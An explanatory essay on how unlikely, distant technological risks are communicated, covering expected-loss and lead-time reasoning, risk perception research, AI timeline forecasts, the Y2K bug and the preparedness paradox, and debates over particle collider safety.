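# How unlikely and distant technological risks are explained to the public

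## Why unlikely and distant dangers are hard to talk about

Risk communication is the study and practice of telling people about dangers. Many dangers, such as car crashes and floods, have a long record that shows roughly how often they cause harm. A new technology can pose a danger that has no such record, that may be decades away or may never happen, and that would do great damage if it happened.

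Suppose an engineer believes that a fault in a widely used technology has about one chance in ten of causing a disaster within the next forty years. Replacing the technology would take ten years. If she tells the public that the matter is urgent, people may remember her as someone who raised a false alarm, because probably nothing will happen for a long time. If she says there is nothing to worry about, the replacement may start too late. If she says that the disaster is unlikely and that work should start at once, many listeners will hear a contradiction. Even if preparation prevents the disaster, people will tend to conclude that the warning was needless (the preparedness paradox).

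Her three options correspond to three kinds of public message found in most arguments about such dangers. *Alarm* is the message that a danger is urgent and that ordinary effort will not meet it. *Measured preparation* is the message that protective work should start now, although the harm is uncertain or distant and there is no cause for panic. *Dismissal* is the message that the danger is not real, or is too remote to deserve effort now. One person may send all three at different times. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Peter Sandman (2016) looked back on more than forty years as a risk communication consultant. He had tried to make people more alarmed about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but had spent more of his career making people less alarmed about hazardous waste sites, industrial emissions and food additives.

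### The case for starting early

Risk analysts usually begin with expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Sandman (2004), in *Worst Case Scenarios*, gives the example of a technology with a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people. Its expected toll is ten deaths, the same as for a technology that is sure to kill ten people.

Expected loss measures how much a danger matters, but a planner deciding when to act also needs the lead time, which is how long it takes to finish protecting against the danger once work begins. Starting now is worthwhile when its cost is less than the loss it would avoid multiplied by the chance that the harm arrives before a later start could finish.

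The engineer's case shows how the rule works. Suppose the one-in-ten chance of disaster is spread evenly over the forty years, at 0.25% a year, and that a disaster would cost $400 billion and the replacement programme $2 billion. The government can start now and finish in year ten, or wait five years and finish in year fifteen. Neither plan would prevent a disaster before year ten, so the choice matters only for the five years between the two finish dates. The chance of disaster in those years is 1.25%, which makes the expected loss $5 billion. That exceeds the programme's $2 billion cost, so starting now is the better plan, even though there is a 90% chance that no disaster happens in the whole forty years. Economists would discount the future loss, but at 3% a year it would still be about $3.5 billion, and starting now would still be better. If the chance of disaster over the forty years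 were only 2%, the avoided loss would be $1 billion and waiting would be better.

Officials more often propose to wait for clear evidence than to wait a fixed number of years. Suppose an unmistakable sign would come three years before the disaster. A ten-year programme that began at the sign would finish seven years too late, whenever the disaster came. The early start would then protect against any disaster from year ten to year forty, which has a 7.5% chance of happening, and that protection would be worth $30 billion. Long lead times make it necessary to act on a danger that may not be real. If the replacement took only two years, the government could safely wait for the sign and might never have to spend anything.

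The philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to advanced AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He expects the uncertainty about when it will arrive to last until the events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses will be possible. In his view, a minister who hears that experts disagree and then plans on whichever date suits is like a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists the same error, treating "we don't know" as permission to continue as usual, among common mistakes.

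The probability is a weak point in all such calculations. Sandman's 2016 essay discusses a report in which the Global Priorities Project said an extinction event was over five times more likely than a car crash to kill a typical person. The comparison relied on a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction, taken from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. Stern had assumed this figure, not estimated it, for a modelling exercise about how to weigh the interests of future generations. *The Atlantic* based an article on the comparison, a critic on Tumblr traced the number to its source, and the group published a correction.

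One way to rely less on a doubtful probability is to work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. In the engineer's choice between starting now and starting in five years, the two plans break even at a probability of about 4% over forty years, before discounting. People who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 4%.

### Why listeners reason differently

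Sandman says that "no one, not even mathematicians, thinks like a mathematician." People who are told that a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people conclude that it will probably kill nobody and just might kill ten million. They do not think about the expected number of deaths, which is ten.

*Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, is an influential account of what shapes people's judgments of risk. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly each one seemed, and found that most of the ratings fell into two clusters. One, which Slovic called dread, covers hazards that people feel they can't control, that could kill many at once, and whose risks and benefits fall on different people. The other, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, can't be observed directly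 and have delayed effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' judgments of risk followed expected yearly deaths much more closely.

By Slovic's account, the engineer's fault should frighten people because it is new, invisible and potentially catastrophic. Once frightened, they may hardly notice her careful "one in ten". In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on the bad outcome and think too little about how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked participants to imagine a study with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock and say how much they would pay to avoid it. The median offer was $7 when the chance was 1% and $10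 when it was 99%. Among other participants, who faced losing $20 instead of a shock, the medians were $1 and $18.

Sunstein then ran his own experiment, asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold rise in the risk raised the average offer by 173% with a plain description of the cancer and by 81% with a gruesome one. The difference was in the direction he had predicted but was not statistically significant, so the shock experiment is stronger evidence about the role of emotion.

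People also judge small probabilities badly when they are calm. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, whose work Sunstein reviews, found that people offered about the same insurance premium whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in ten million. Each participant saw only one of the risks, and a tiny probability is hard to judge without another to compare it with. In other insurance experiments, people treated risks below some level of probability as zero and would pay almost nothing to insure against them, but they offered far more than the expected loss for risks above that level. It may be sensible for a private person to ignore a one-in-500,000 risk, but a government whose 200 million citizens all face that risk should expect 400 of them to suffer the harm. An official and a citizen can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same risk deserves attention.

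These experiments gave participants exact odds, which the public seldom has for a new technology. Sunstein concedes that focusing on the worst case may be defensible when nobody can assign a probability. Some of what looks like probability neglect in arguments about distant dangers may be a reasonable response to not knowing the odds.

Sandman distinguishes between hazard, which is how much harm a risk is likely to do, and outrage, his word for everything else about a risk that upsets people. Outrage includes fear as well as anger, and it rises when a risk is imposed rather than chosen, when it seems unfair or exotic, and when the people in charge seem untrustworthy. In an example he first published in 1987, Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country, while Hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Both have an expected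 toll of 50 deaths a year, but the public will probably accept A and refuse B.

Sandman and colleagues used simulations, also reported by Sunstein, to try to measure how much outrage affects people's sense of threat. They compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which provokes strong outrage, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that upsets few people. Outrage changed the sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in the actual risk did. When the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, outrage still had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

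Health authorities still use this distinction. Hooker, Capon and Leask (2017) apply Sandman's slogan "risk = hazard + outrage" to cases where the risk is low and concern is high. enHealth's *Risk Communication Assessment Tool (RCAT) and accompanying interactive tool (RCATi)* (2025), which is Australian government guidance, provides a spreadsheet in which officials rate hazard and outrage separately. Sandman advises warning people when hazard is high and outrage is low, reassuring them when hazard is low and outrage is high, and helping them cope when both are high. This advice only works if someone can say how high the hazard is. Experts often disagree about that when a danger has never happened, so two honest experts who follow Sandman's scheme can send opposite messages.

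Outrage also helps to explain why the public can treat the same kind of danger as terrifying at one time and laughable at another. The severity of a danger is a reason to take precautions, while its low probability is a reason not to bother. The two are logically compatible, but Sandman observes that most people find it hard to keep both in mind, so they either fixate on how bad the danger would be or dismiss it as unlikely. People who are already upset tend to fixate on how bad it would be. Measured preparation is therefore harder to encourage than alarm or dismissal, because it requires people to consider both severity and probability.

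The largest catastrophes often fail to get the public's attention, even though they are exotic and memorable, and Sandman gives several reasons. Some people find the prospect unbearable and go into denial, and a louder warning makes matters worse for them. Others think that nobody can do anything about the problem, or do not see it as theirs. An extremely unlikely event is also hard to believe in, so people treat it as impossible. And the proposed remedy may upset people more than the danger does, as when Americans in the 1980s feared Soviet domination more than nuclear war.

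It is less clear what a speaker should do about all this. Sunstein advises governments that want more concern about a real danger to describe the worst case and leave out the statistics. He made the same point in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article on the neglect of disasters, arguing that people who picture the worst outcome are likely to try to avoid it. Sandman thinks this can backfire with ambivalent listeners, because they take whichever side the speaker neglects, like riders on a seesaw. He gives the example of American chemical plants that had to tell their neighbours about the worst accident they could have. Neighbours worried when managers insisted that the accident was very unlikely, but when managers dwelt on how many people it could kill, neighbours soon objected that it was surely very unlikely.

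Sunstein bases his recommendation on experiments about imagined shocks and illnesses, while Sandman bases his on consulting experience with real communities, without a control group to show what would have happened otherwise. Sandman limits the seesaw to ambivalent people and regards it as mostly a short-term effect.

### A forecast is a spread of dates

So far the engineer's forecast has put the same chance on every year, which keeps the sums simple. Real forecasters usually think some years are more likely than others, and an honest forecast spreads probability over many dates. People commonly reduce that spread to a single date in one of two ways. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The modal date is the one the forecaster thinks is most likely.

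A forecast's most likely year and its median can be years apart. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, who predicted when an AI system would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In his forecast from early 2026, the most likely year was 2028, but he saw only a 27% chance that the event would have happened by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The median is later than the most likely year because the event cannot happen before today but could be delayed for a very long time.

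A forecast date can be the mode, which is the single most likely year, or the median, which is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Readers who do not know which they have been given can easily see a change of mind where there was little or none. In 2025 Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, but the team kept the scenario at 2027 because that was still his modal year and changing it would have been annoying. Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with newer medians and reported a larger delay than the forecasters had made. The AI Futures Project's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), shows Kokotajlo's median moving from 2028 to the end of 2030. The forecasts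 have since moved earlier again. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

Under the rule about lead time, someone deciding when to start work needs to know the probability that the forecast event will happen before the work could be finished. Neither the median nor the mode gives this. Ord uses the example of writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years from first plan to real influence. His median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038, but he gave it about a one in five chance of arriving within the next five years. A book begun at once would therefore have about a four in five chance of being in time.

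## The year 2000 computer bug: a warning that was heeded and then mocked

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the year 2000 bug, or Y2K, a fault that might have made computers fail when 1999 turned into 2000. When the date came, very little went wrong, and many people decided the whole thing had been a hoax. Others believe the repairs prevented a disaster, and the two sides still disagree.

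### How the fault worked

In the 1960s computer memory was scarce and expensive, so programmers left out the first two digits of the year. The historian Zachary Loeb, writing in Newsday, gives the example of 22 October 1965, which a computer would store as 102265. Programmers assumed their work would be replaced long before 2000, but organisations kept building on it. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Department of Commerce, stated that very few systems were free of code or records from the 1970s and 1980s.

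Suppose a pension office's program calculates people's ages by subtracting their two-digit year of birth from the two-digit current year. For someone born in 1965, it calculates 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. The program might crash, reject the record, or drop the minus sign and start paying a pension to a 35-year-old. The same fault had already affected very old people. Loeb mentions a 104-year-old woman who received an order to report to kindergarten, because a program that uses only two digits calculates the same age for someone who is 104 as for someone who is four.

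Some of the embedded chips inside industrial machines do similar calculations. They subtract one clock reading from another to measure, for example, the flow through a pump or the gap between two trains. If the year changed during a measurement, the chip could register time running backwards.

Programmers could repair software by storing all four digits of the year. Where there was no room, as The Conversation explains, they could tell the program to treat years from 00 to 50 as the 2000s and years from 51 to 99 as the 1900s. The pension program would then subtract 1965 from 2000 and get 35. The hard part was finding every date and checking that the repair had not broken anything else. The railway company Union Pacific had 12 million lines of code to convert and estimated the job would take 100 people a year.

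### A known deadline and an unknown danger

The year 2000 bug had a fixed deadline, whereas nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break today's encryption. An organisation could therefore count backwards from 2000 to see when it had to start work. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalled working at a bank that was installing new accounting software in 1986. His manager noticed that the software used two-digit years. Installation would last until 1990, and the bank would then have at most four years before it had to start removing the software. Senior managers replied that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. The manager resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs.

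The size of the danger was much harder to judge. Economists had no earlier cases to learn from. The New York Review of Books reported in 1999 that the world's equipment contained about 50 billion microchips, and that it was nearly impossible to find out how many would cause trouble. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reported that test results had lowered the forecast to 0.001% by the end of 1999. For 50 billion chips, the expected number of failures fell from at least a billion to about 500,000.

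### Who said what before 2000

The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about the bug in 1971, but it attracted little attention until 1993, when the consultant Peter de Jager published an article called "Doomsday 2000". In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote to President Clinton that without quick action the computer could become "the curse of the age". In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, warned that at their current pace federal agencies would not repair all their critical systems in time. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee on Y2K, as unsure in June 1998 whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession.

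Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, forecast a worldwide recession, mainly because he expected the bug to interrupt oil supplies. Brown and Campbell noted that few other analysts agreed. When the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveyed 37 forecasters in May 1999, they predicted on average that the bug would add 0.3% to the American economy that year, as firms stocked up, and take 0.3% away the next.

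Some people expected civilisation to collapse, and stored food, water and guns. A few, such as the Christian fundamentalist writer Gary North, gave the collapse a religious meaning. Those who expected collapse were a small minority, but about a year before the deadline, 59% of people in a Time/CNN poll said they were somewhat or very concerned.

Anderson, by then a computer scientist at Cambridge, was one of the few experts who put numbers on the danger. In July 1998 he told his university that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than two days, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. He explained that the 5% was only a rough guide, meaning that a disaster probably wouldn't happen but was worth planning for. He had also bought a secluded country house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly in case the bug caused civil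 unrest.

A small group of sceptics thought most of the repairs unnecessary. One of them, the Australian economist John Quiggin, argued in newspaper articles in 1999 that computers had always made mistakes and that organisations knew how to cope with them. He recommended repairing the few systems that could not be allowed to fail and mending the rest only if they broke, a policy known as "fix on failure".

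Officials had to speed up the repairs without starting a panic. In 1998 Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and put John Koskinen in charge. In November 1999 Koskinen told Congress that electricity, banking and telephone networks were ready, but that "there will be problems" (*Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, State Department International Information Programs, 1999). He still considered public overreaction "in some ways our greatest challenge", but added that "our goal is not public complacency". Clinton said that Y2K should be the "last headache of the 20th century, not the first crisis of the 21st" (*Clinton Y2K Concerns*, CBS News).

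Koskinen worried that overreaction could do harm even if every computer worked. Anderson describes a British medical practice that began giving vulnerable patients 90 days' medicine at a time instead of 30. That was prudent for one practice, but if every practice had done it, supplies would soon have run out. Koskinen therefore suggested keeping at least three days' food and water, and asked people to buy it early to avoid a last-minute rush. In Britain, when the government agency Action 2000 tried to recommend storing a few weeks' supplies, government press officers immediately contradicted it.

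Listeners could still hear a measured message as an alarming one. In March 1999 the Senate committee predicted some disruption but no long breakdown of essential services, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Webster (1999), who had written a Y2K survival guide, published a commentary on the report the next day titled *Darker Than You Think*. Anderson found that his early warnings got massive coverage, while his later reassurances bored reporters. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body that coordinated national efforts, concluded from experience that bland assurances did not work and that people were more likely to trust detailed lists of which systems were ready.

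### What it cost and what failed

The Department of Commerce estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on the bug, or $365 per resident. The research firm International Data Corporation put the figure at $134 billion, and another firm, the Gartner Group, put it at $150–225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from the Cooperation Center's figure of about $200 billion, which covered only private companies, to the $500 billion suggested by a *Newsweek* journalist.

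The estimates differ partly because nobody agreed on a method. Many organisations counted their lines of code and assumed that each would cost a dollar to check and repair. In 1996 the usual estimate was one to two dollars a line, but automated tools later cut the cost to a few cents. Estimators also had to decide what to count. Many organisations replaced old computers that they would have replaced a few years later anyway, and counting the full price of the new machines gives a much higher estimate than counting only the cost of buying them early.

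Hundreds of systems failed despite the repairs. The Senate committee's list includes $50 million in American health insurance payments that arrived a day late, 800 slot machines that shut down in Delaware, and a boiler pump failure that left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heating. Some British birth certificates gave the year as 1900. A faulty repair caused one of the more serious failures. According to *A Tale of Two Thousands*, published in Communications of the ACM, the Pentagon could not process any satellite intelligence for almost three hours and received only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days afterwards.

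The committee found no serious disruption anywhere. It could not verify every case on its list or prove that Y2K was the cause. But it suspected that most failures never became public, because organisations had no reason to advertise them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported many.

### Was the money wasted?

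Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, makes the most detailed case that the Y2K effort was excessive. His main evidence is that countries and firms that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. The country repaired only critical systems, and most Y2K campaigners thought it repaired too few of those. Many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries did nothing, and few of them had any trouble in January 2000.

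Anderson reached a similar conclusion before the deadline, after helping to survey more than a hundred departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge. None of the faults found would have seriously harmed the university if everyone had ignored them until January. When an electronic door system failed, for instance, staff could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. But some expensive equipment, including medical and scientific scanners, would have failed if the manufacturers had not supplied software fixes. The survey is good evidence that much of the checking by customers was wasted, but not that the manufacturers' work was.

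Quiggin also argues that the sceptics could have been confident before the deadline. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the early errors were a poor guide to how the systems that ran daily operations might behave in the new year. Brown and Campbell pointed out that early errors tended to affect forecasts and schedules, which an organisation can often do without for a while. Many of the systems that worked in 1999 had also already been repaired.

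Defenders of the effort reply that countries like Italy benefited from work done elsewhere. Software companies sent patches to customers worldwide. Engineers in countries that started early had tested power stations, lifts and telephone exchanges and found serious faults in only a few kinds of equipment, so late starters knew where to look. Quiggin answers that this contradicts the original warning that every device needed checking. He also asks why Australia did not copy Italy and wait. That is a fair question for many individual organisations, but not everyone could have waited, because someone had to write the patches and do the first tests.

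Another reply is that some countries had fewer computers to go wrong. This is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. He also notes that countries with older computers should have had more trouble. The Cooperation Center compared 50 countries' spending after adjusting for the number of automated systems in each, and its index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Having fewer computers cannot by itself explain the remaining gap. The Center also suggests that late starters paid less and that some countries' spending was easier to see, which may explain part of it.

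The strongest evidence for the repairs is that programmers found real faults when they tested their systems. Quiggin (2005) dismissed such reports as anecdotes in *Mini Y2K on the way*. When he returned to the subject in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, a software engineer replied that his team had found problems that would have affected a company providing medical tests to millions of people in Queensland. Quiggin accepted that the repairs had been a success for large organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates. He objected to giving everyone else the same treatment, which extended to checking whether microwave ovens would work.

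Surveys before the deadline also indicate that the faults were common and that most were easy to fix after they appeared. More than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K failures, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Overall, the evidence supports Quiggin about small firms and minor devices, and supports the programmers about at least some large systems.

Nobody knows how much of the money went to each of the two, because neither the American nor the Australian government rigorously evaluated its spending. Quiggin points out that Australia's final report on a programme thought to have cost A$12 billion was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The Senate committee judged the American spending justified because the research and testimony of 1998 and early 1999 had convinced its members that the threat was real. That is a reasonable defence of the decision,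 but it does not show what would have happened without the repairs. Researchers could have investigated this by running unrepaired copies of important programs with the clocks set forward, or by comparing similar firms that had and had not made repairs.

The avoidable waste may have been smaller than the $100 billion total suggests. Quiggin says there was enough evidence to change course by early 1999, but by Brown and Campbell's figures, American organisations had already spent roughly two-thirds of that money by then.

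### The preparedness paradox

The mockery began at once. In *Rankin On Thursday*, published on 6 January 2000, a New Zealand columnist was already answering claims that computer consultants had invented the bug to make money (Rankin, 2000). The programmers got little credit. One recalled in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* that his company had rewarded a five-year project with lunch and a pen (Uenuma, 2019).

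People should have expected a quiet January 2000 if the bug was harmless, or if it was dangerous and the repairs had worked, yet they treated the quiet as proof that the bug had been harmless. This is known as the preparedness paradox. Suppose someone in 1998 thought the bug was as likely to be dangerous as harmless, and that repairs had a 95% chance of preventing the danger. When nothing happened in a country that had made the repairs, their estimate of the chance that the bug was dangerous should have fallen only from 50% to 49%.

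A quiet January in a country that had made no repairs would be much better evidence. If a dangerous bug would have spared such a country only 20% of the time, the same person's estimate should fall from 50% to 17%. The argument about Italy matters so much because it affects that 20% figure. Defenders of the repairs in effect argue that the figure is too low, because patches from abroad protected countries that did little themselves. If the right figure is 70%, the estimate should fall only to 41%.

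People who raise false alarms can also use the paradox to defend themselves, since they can always credit preparation with preventing a disaster that was never coming. Koskinen spent the last hours of 1999 on a flight to New York, to show the public that flying was safe. "If nobody had done anything," he told Uenuma twenty years later, "I wouldn't have taken the flight." He may well be right that the preparation was needed, but a safe flight after the preparation could not show that.

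Warnings about countries that had supposedly failed to prepare are easier to judge. In November 1999 the British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some places. The predicted breakdowns did not happen. The Senate committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising", and suggested that outsiders had missed a burst of repairs in the last two months of 1999. The forecasters had overestimated either the danger of the bug or the time needed to fix it.

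## Particle colliders: whether to call a tiny probability zero

A particle collider accelerates beams of atomic nuclei or smaller particles and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. Before two large colliders opened, some people feared that the collisions would destroy the Earth. Particle physicists agreed that this would not happen. The main precaution available was to leave the machine switched off, whereas the year 2000 bug required long repairs that had to start early. The dispute was over how to describe a risk that was extremely small and might be zero.

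### How the fears spread

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. A reader, Walter Wagner, wrote to *Scientific American*, worried that the collider might create a black hole, whose gravity is so strong that even light cannot escape. *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article (Johnson, 2009), recounts what followed. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the magazine that a black hole was not credible, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might make strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of an unusual form of matter. In theory, one might convert everything it touched into more of the same, until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres wide. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible". That July the *Sunday Times* ran an article headlined "Big Bang machine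 could destroy Earth".

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that gravity in the collisions would be far too weak to form a black hole. A strangelet disaster was possible only if strange matter was stable in bulk, very small lumps of it lasted long enough to matter, those lumps carried negative charge, and the collider could make them. The reviewers thought each of these four conditions unlikely.

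The black-hole question came back in 2001, when Steven Giddings and other physicists suggested that if space has hidden extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger over tiny distances. In that case the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was building near Geneva, might make a black hole every second. CERN responded in a 2003 safety study that any such black hole would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. But nobody had observed this evaporation, and in 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, called it an open question in a paper he co-wrote. Unruh later said that physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate. By 2008 Wagner was asking a court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the physics.

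### The cosmic-ray argument

Both laboratories also had an argument that did not depend on Hawking's theory. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that collide with everything in their path. If a collider could make something that destroys planets, cosmic rays would have made it already, and astronomers would see the damage.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, compared the collisions planned at CERN with those caused by cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two largest detectors over their planned lifetime. The Earth has therefore already undergone the equivalent of the whole LHC programme more than 100,000 times. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has undergone it about a billion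 times.

The CERN group acknowledged a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. A cosmic ray hits a target that is almost standing still, so anything the collision makes flies on at high speed and might pass through the Earth. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on and their motions largely cancel out, so a black hole made there might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), by Giddings and the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, examines what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. A black hole with an electric charge would interact strongly with ordinary matter, so the Earth or the Sun would stop it even at high speed. Both have survived, so charged black holes must be harmless or impossible to make. A neutral black hole could pass through the Earth, but some white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead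 stars, are dense enough to stop it. A black hole that could consume the Earth before the Sun dies would consume these stars much faster, and astronomers have observed such stars that are far too old for that to be happening. If black holes grew too slowly to destroy these stars, the Earth would be safe for billions of years.

The last step relies on fewer stars than it may seem to, because strong magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays before they hit. Johnson reports that only eight known white dwarfs clearly had the right properties. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that under a different model of black holes, these stars might survive when the Earth would not. Giddings and Mangano replied that he had used a formula inconsistently, but they did not answer his separate objection about very small black holes. The two physicists whose model Plaga had used later co-wrote a paper arguing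 that the LHC was safe.

Physicists have to redo this work for more powerful machines. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) does so for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, again using white dwarfs and neutron stars.

To assess the risk from strangelets, the Brookhaven reviewers looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times, while RHIC would collide gold nuclei about 2 × 10¹¹ times in ten years. But iron is lighter than gold, and most of the Moon's collisions were less energetic than RHIC's. To use the Moon's survival to set a limit on RHIC's risk, the reviewers had to make assumptions about how strangelets form and whether they would survive being slowed by lunar rock. *Problems with empirical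 bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) describes several ways such limits could fail. Kent added that these did not affect the theoretical reasons for thinking RHIC safe.

### Multiplying by the number of lives

The limits were also less comforting than they looked. The Brookhaven reviewers first calculated, on their most cautious assumptions, that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life was below about one in 10,000. They said this left "a comfortable margin of error", and later tightened the limit to one in 100,000. Three theorists at CERN instead used the observed rate of exploding stars, and got a main limit of one in 50 million.

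In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied these limits by the six billion people then alive, which gave up to 120 expected deaths for one in 50 million and up to 60,000 for one in 100,000. He argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. British rules on radioactive waste capped the yearly risk of killing about five people at one in a million. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with those rules, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be far below one in a million billion.

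He also corrected the CERN theorists' claim that their limit made it "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their limit was equivalent to a risk of one in 500 million a year. If the real risk were that high, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63%.

In response, Alvaro de Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Jaffe and colleagues revised their review, removing the comforting descriptions and declining to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They now stressed that their case rested on basic physics, which in their view ruled out a disaster even without the evidence from the Moon. The original version was still on Brookhaven's website in April 2003.

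Kent was right that the limits alone were not reassuring. De Rújula's remark gives no reason to exempt colliders from the usual calculation of expected loss. But 120 deaths was the most that the evidence from exploding stars allowed, and Kent did not offer it as an estimate. He accepted that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct, so the remaining question was how far to trust the theory.

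### Allowing for a mistake in the safety argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggested a way to include that doubt. A safety report states the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Its readers also need to consider the chance of disaster if the argument contains a serious flaw:

Total risk = (risk if sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance that it is flawed)

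Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. The case where the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a billion to the reader's estimate of the risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times larger. If the disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people alive, the expected toll rises from about 6.5 deaths to more than 650.

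According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the physics implies a probability that low, the chance that someone has made a mistake is far greater, so the total probability of disaster would barely change if the report gave a much smaller figure.

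A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every paper faced as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The CERN theorists' strangelet paper had about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to 0.3%. Physicists found a flaw in the argument for RHIC's safety after the collider had been running for five years. The argument used the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people can only exist on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005 and calculated a yearly risk below one in a trillion. That is lower than the CERN theorists' limit, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

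It is much harder to say how likely a disaster would be if the argument were flawed. If the reader in the example had chosen one in ten billion for this probability instead of one in 10,000, the possibility of a flaw would hardly have affected the total. Ord and colleagues calculated that if the LHC's safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming so low a figure without further argument was overly bold. Their view seems too pessimistic, since finding a mistake in a safety argument would not by itself make it likely that a collider could destroy a planet. Still, their formula shows that the two sides need to discuss the probability of a disaster if the argument is flawed.

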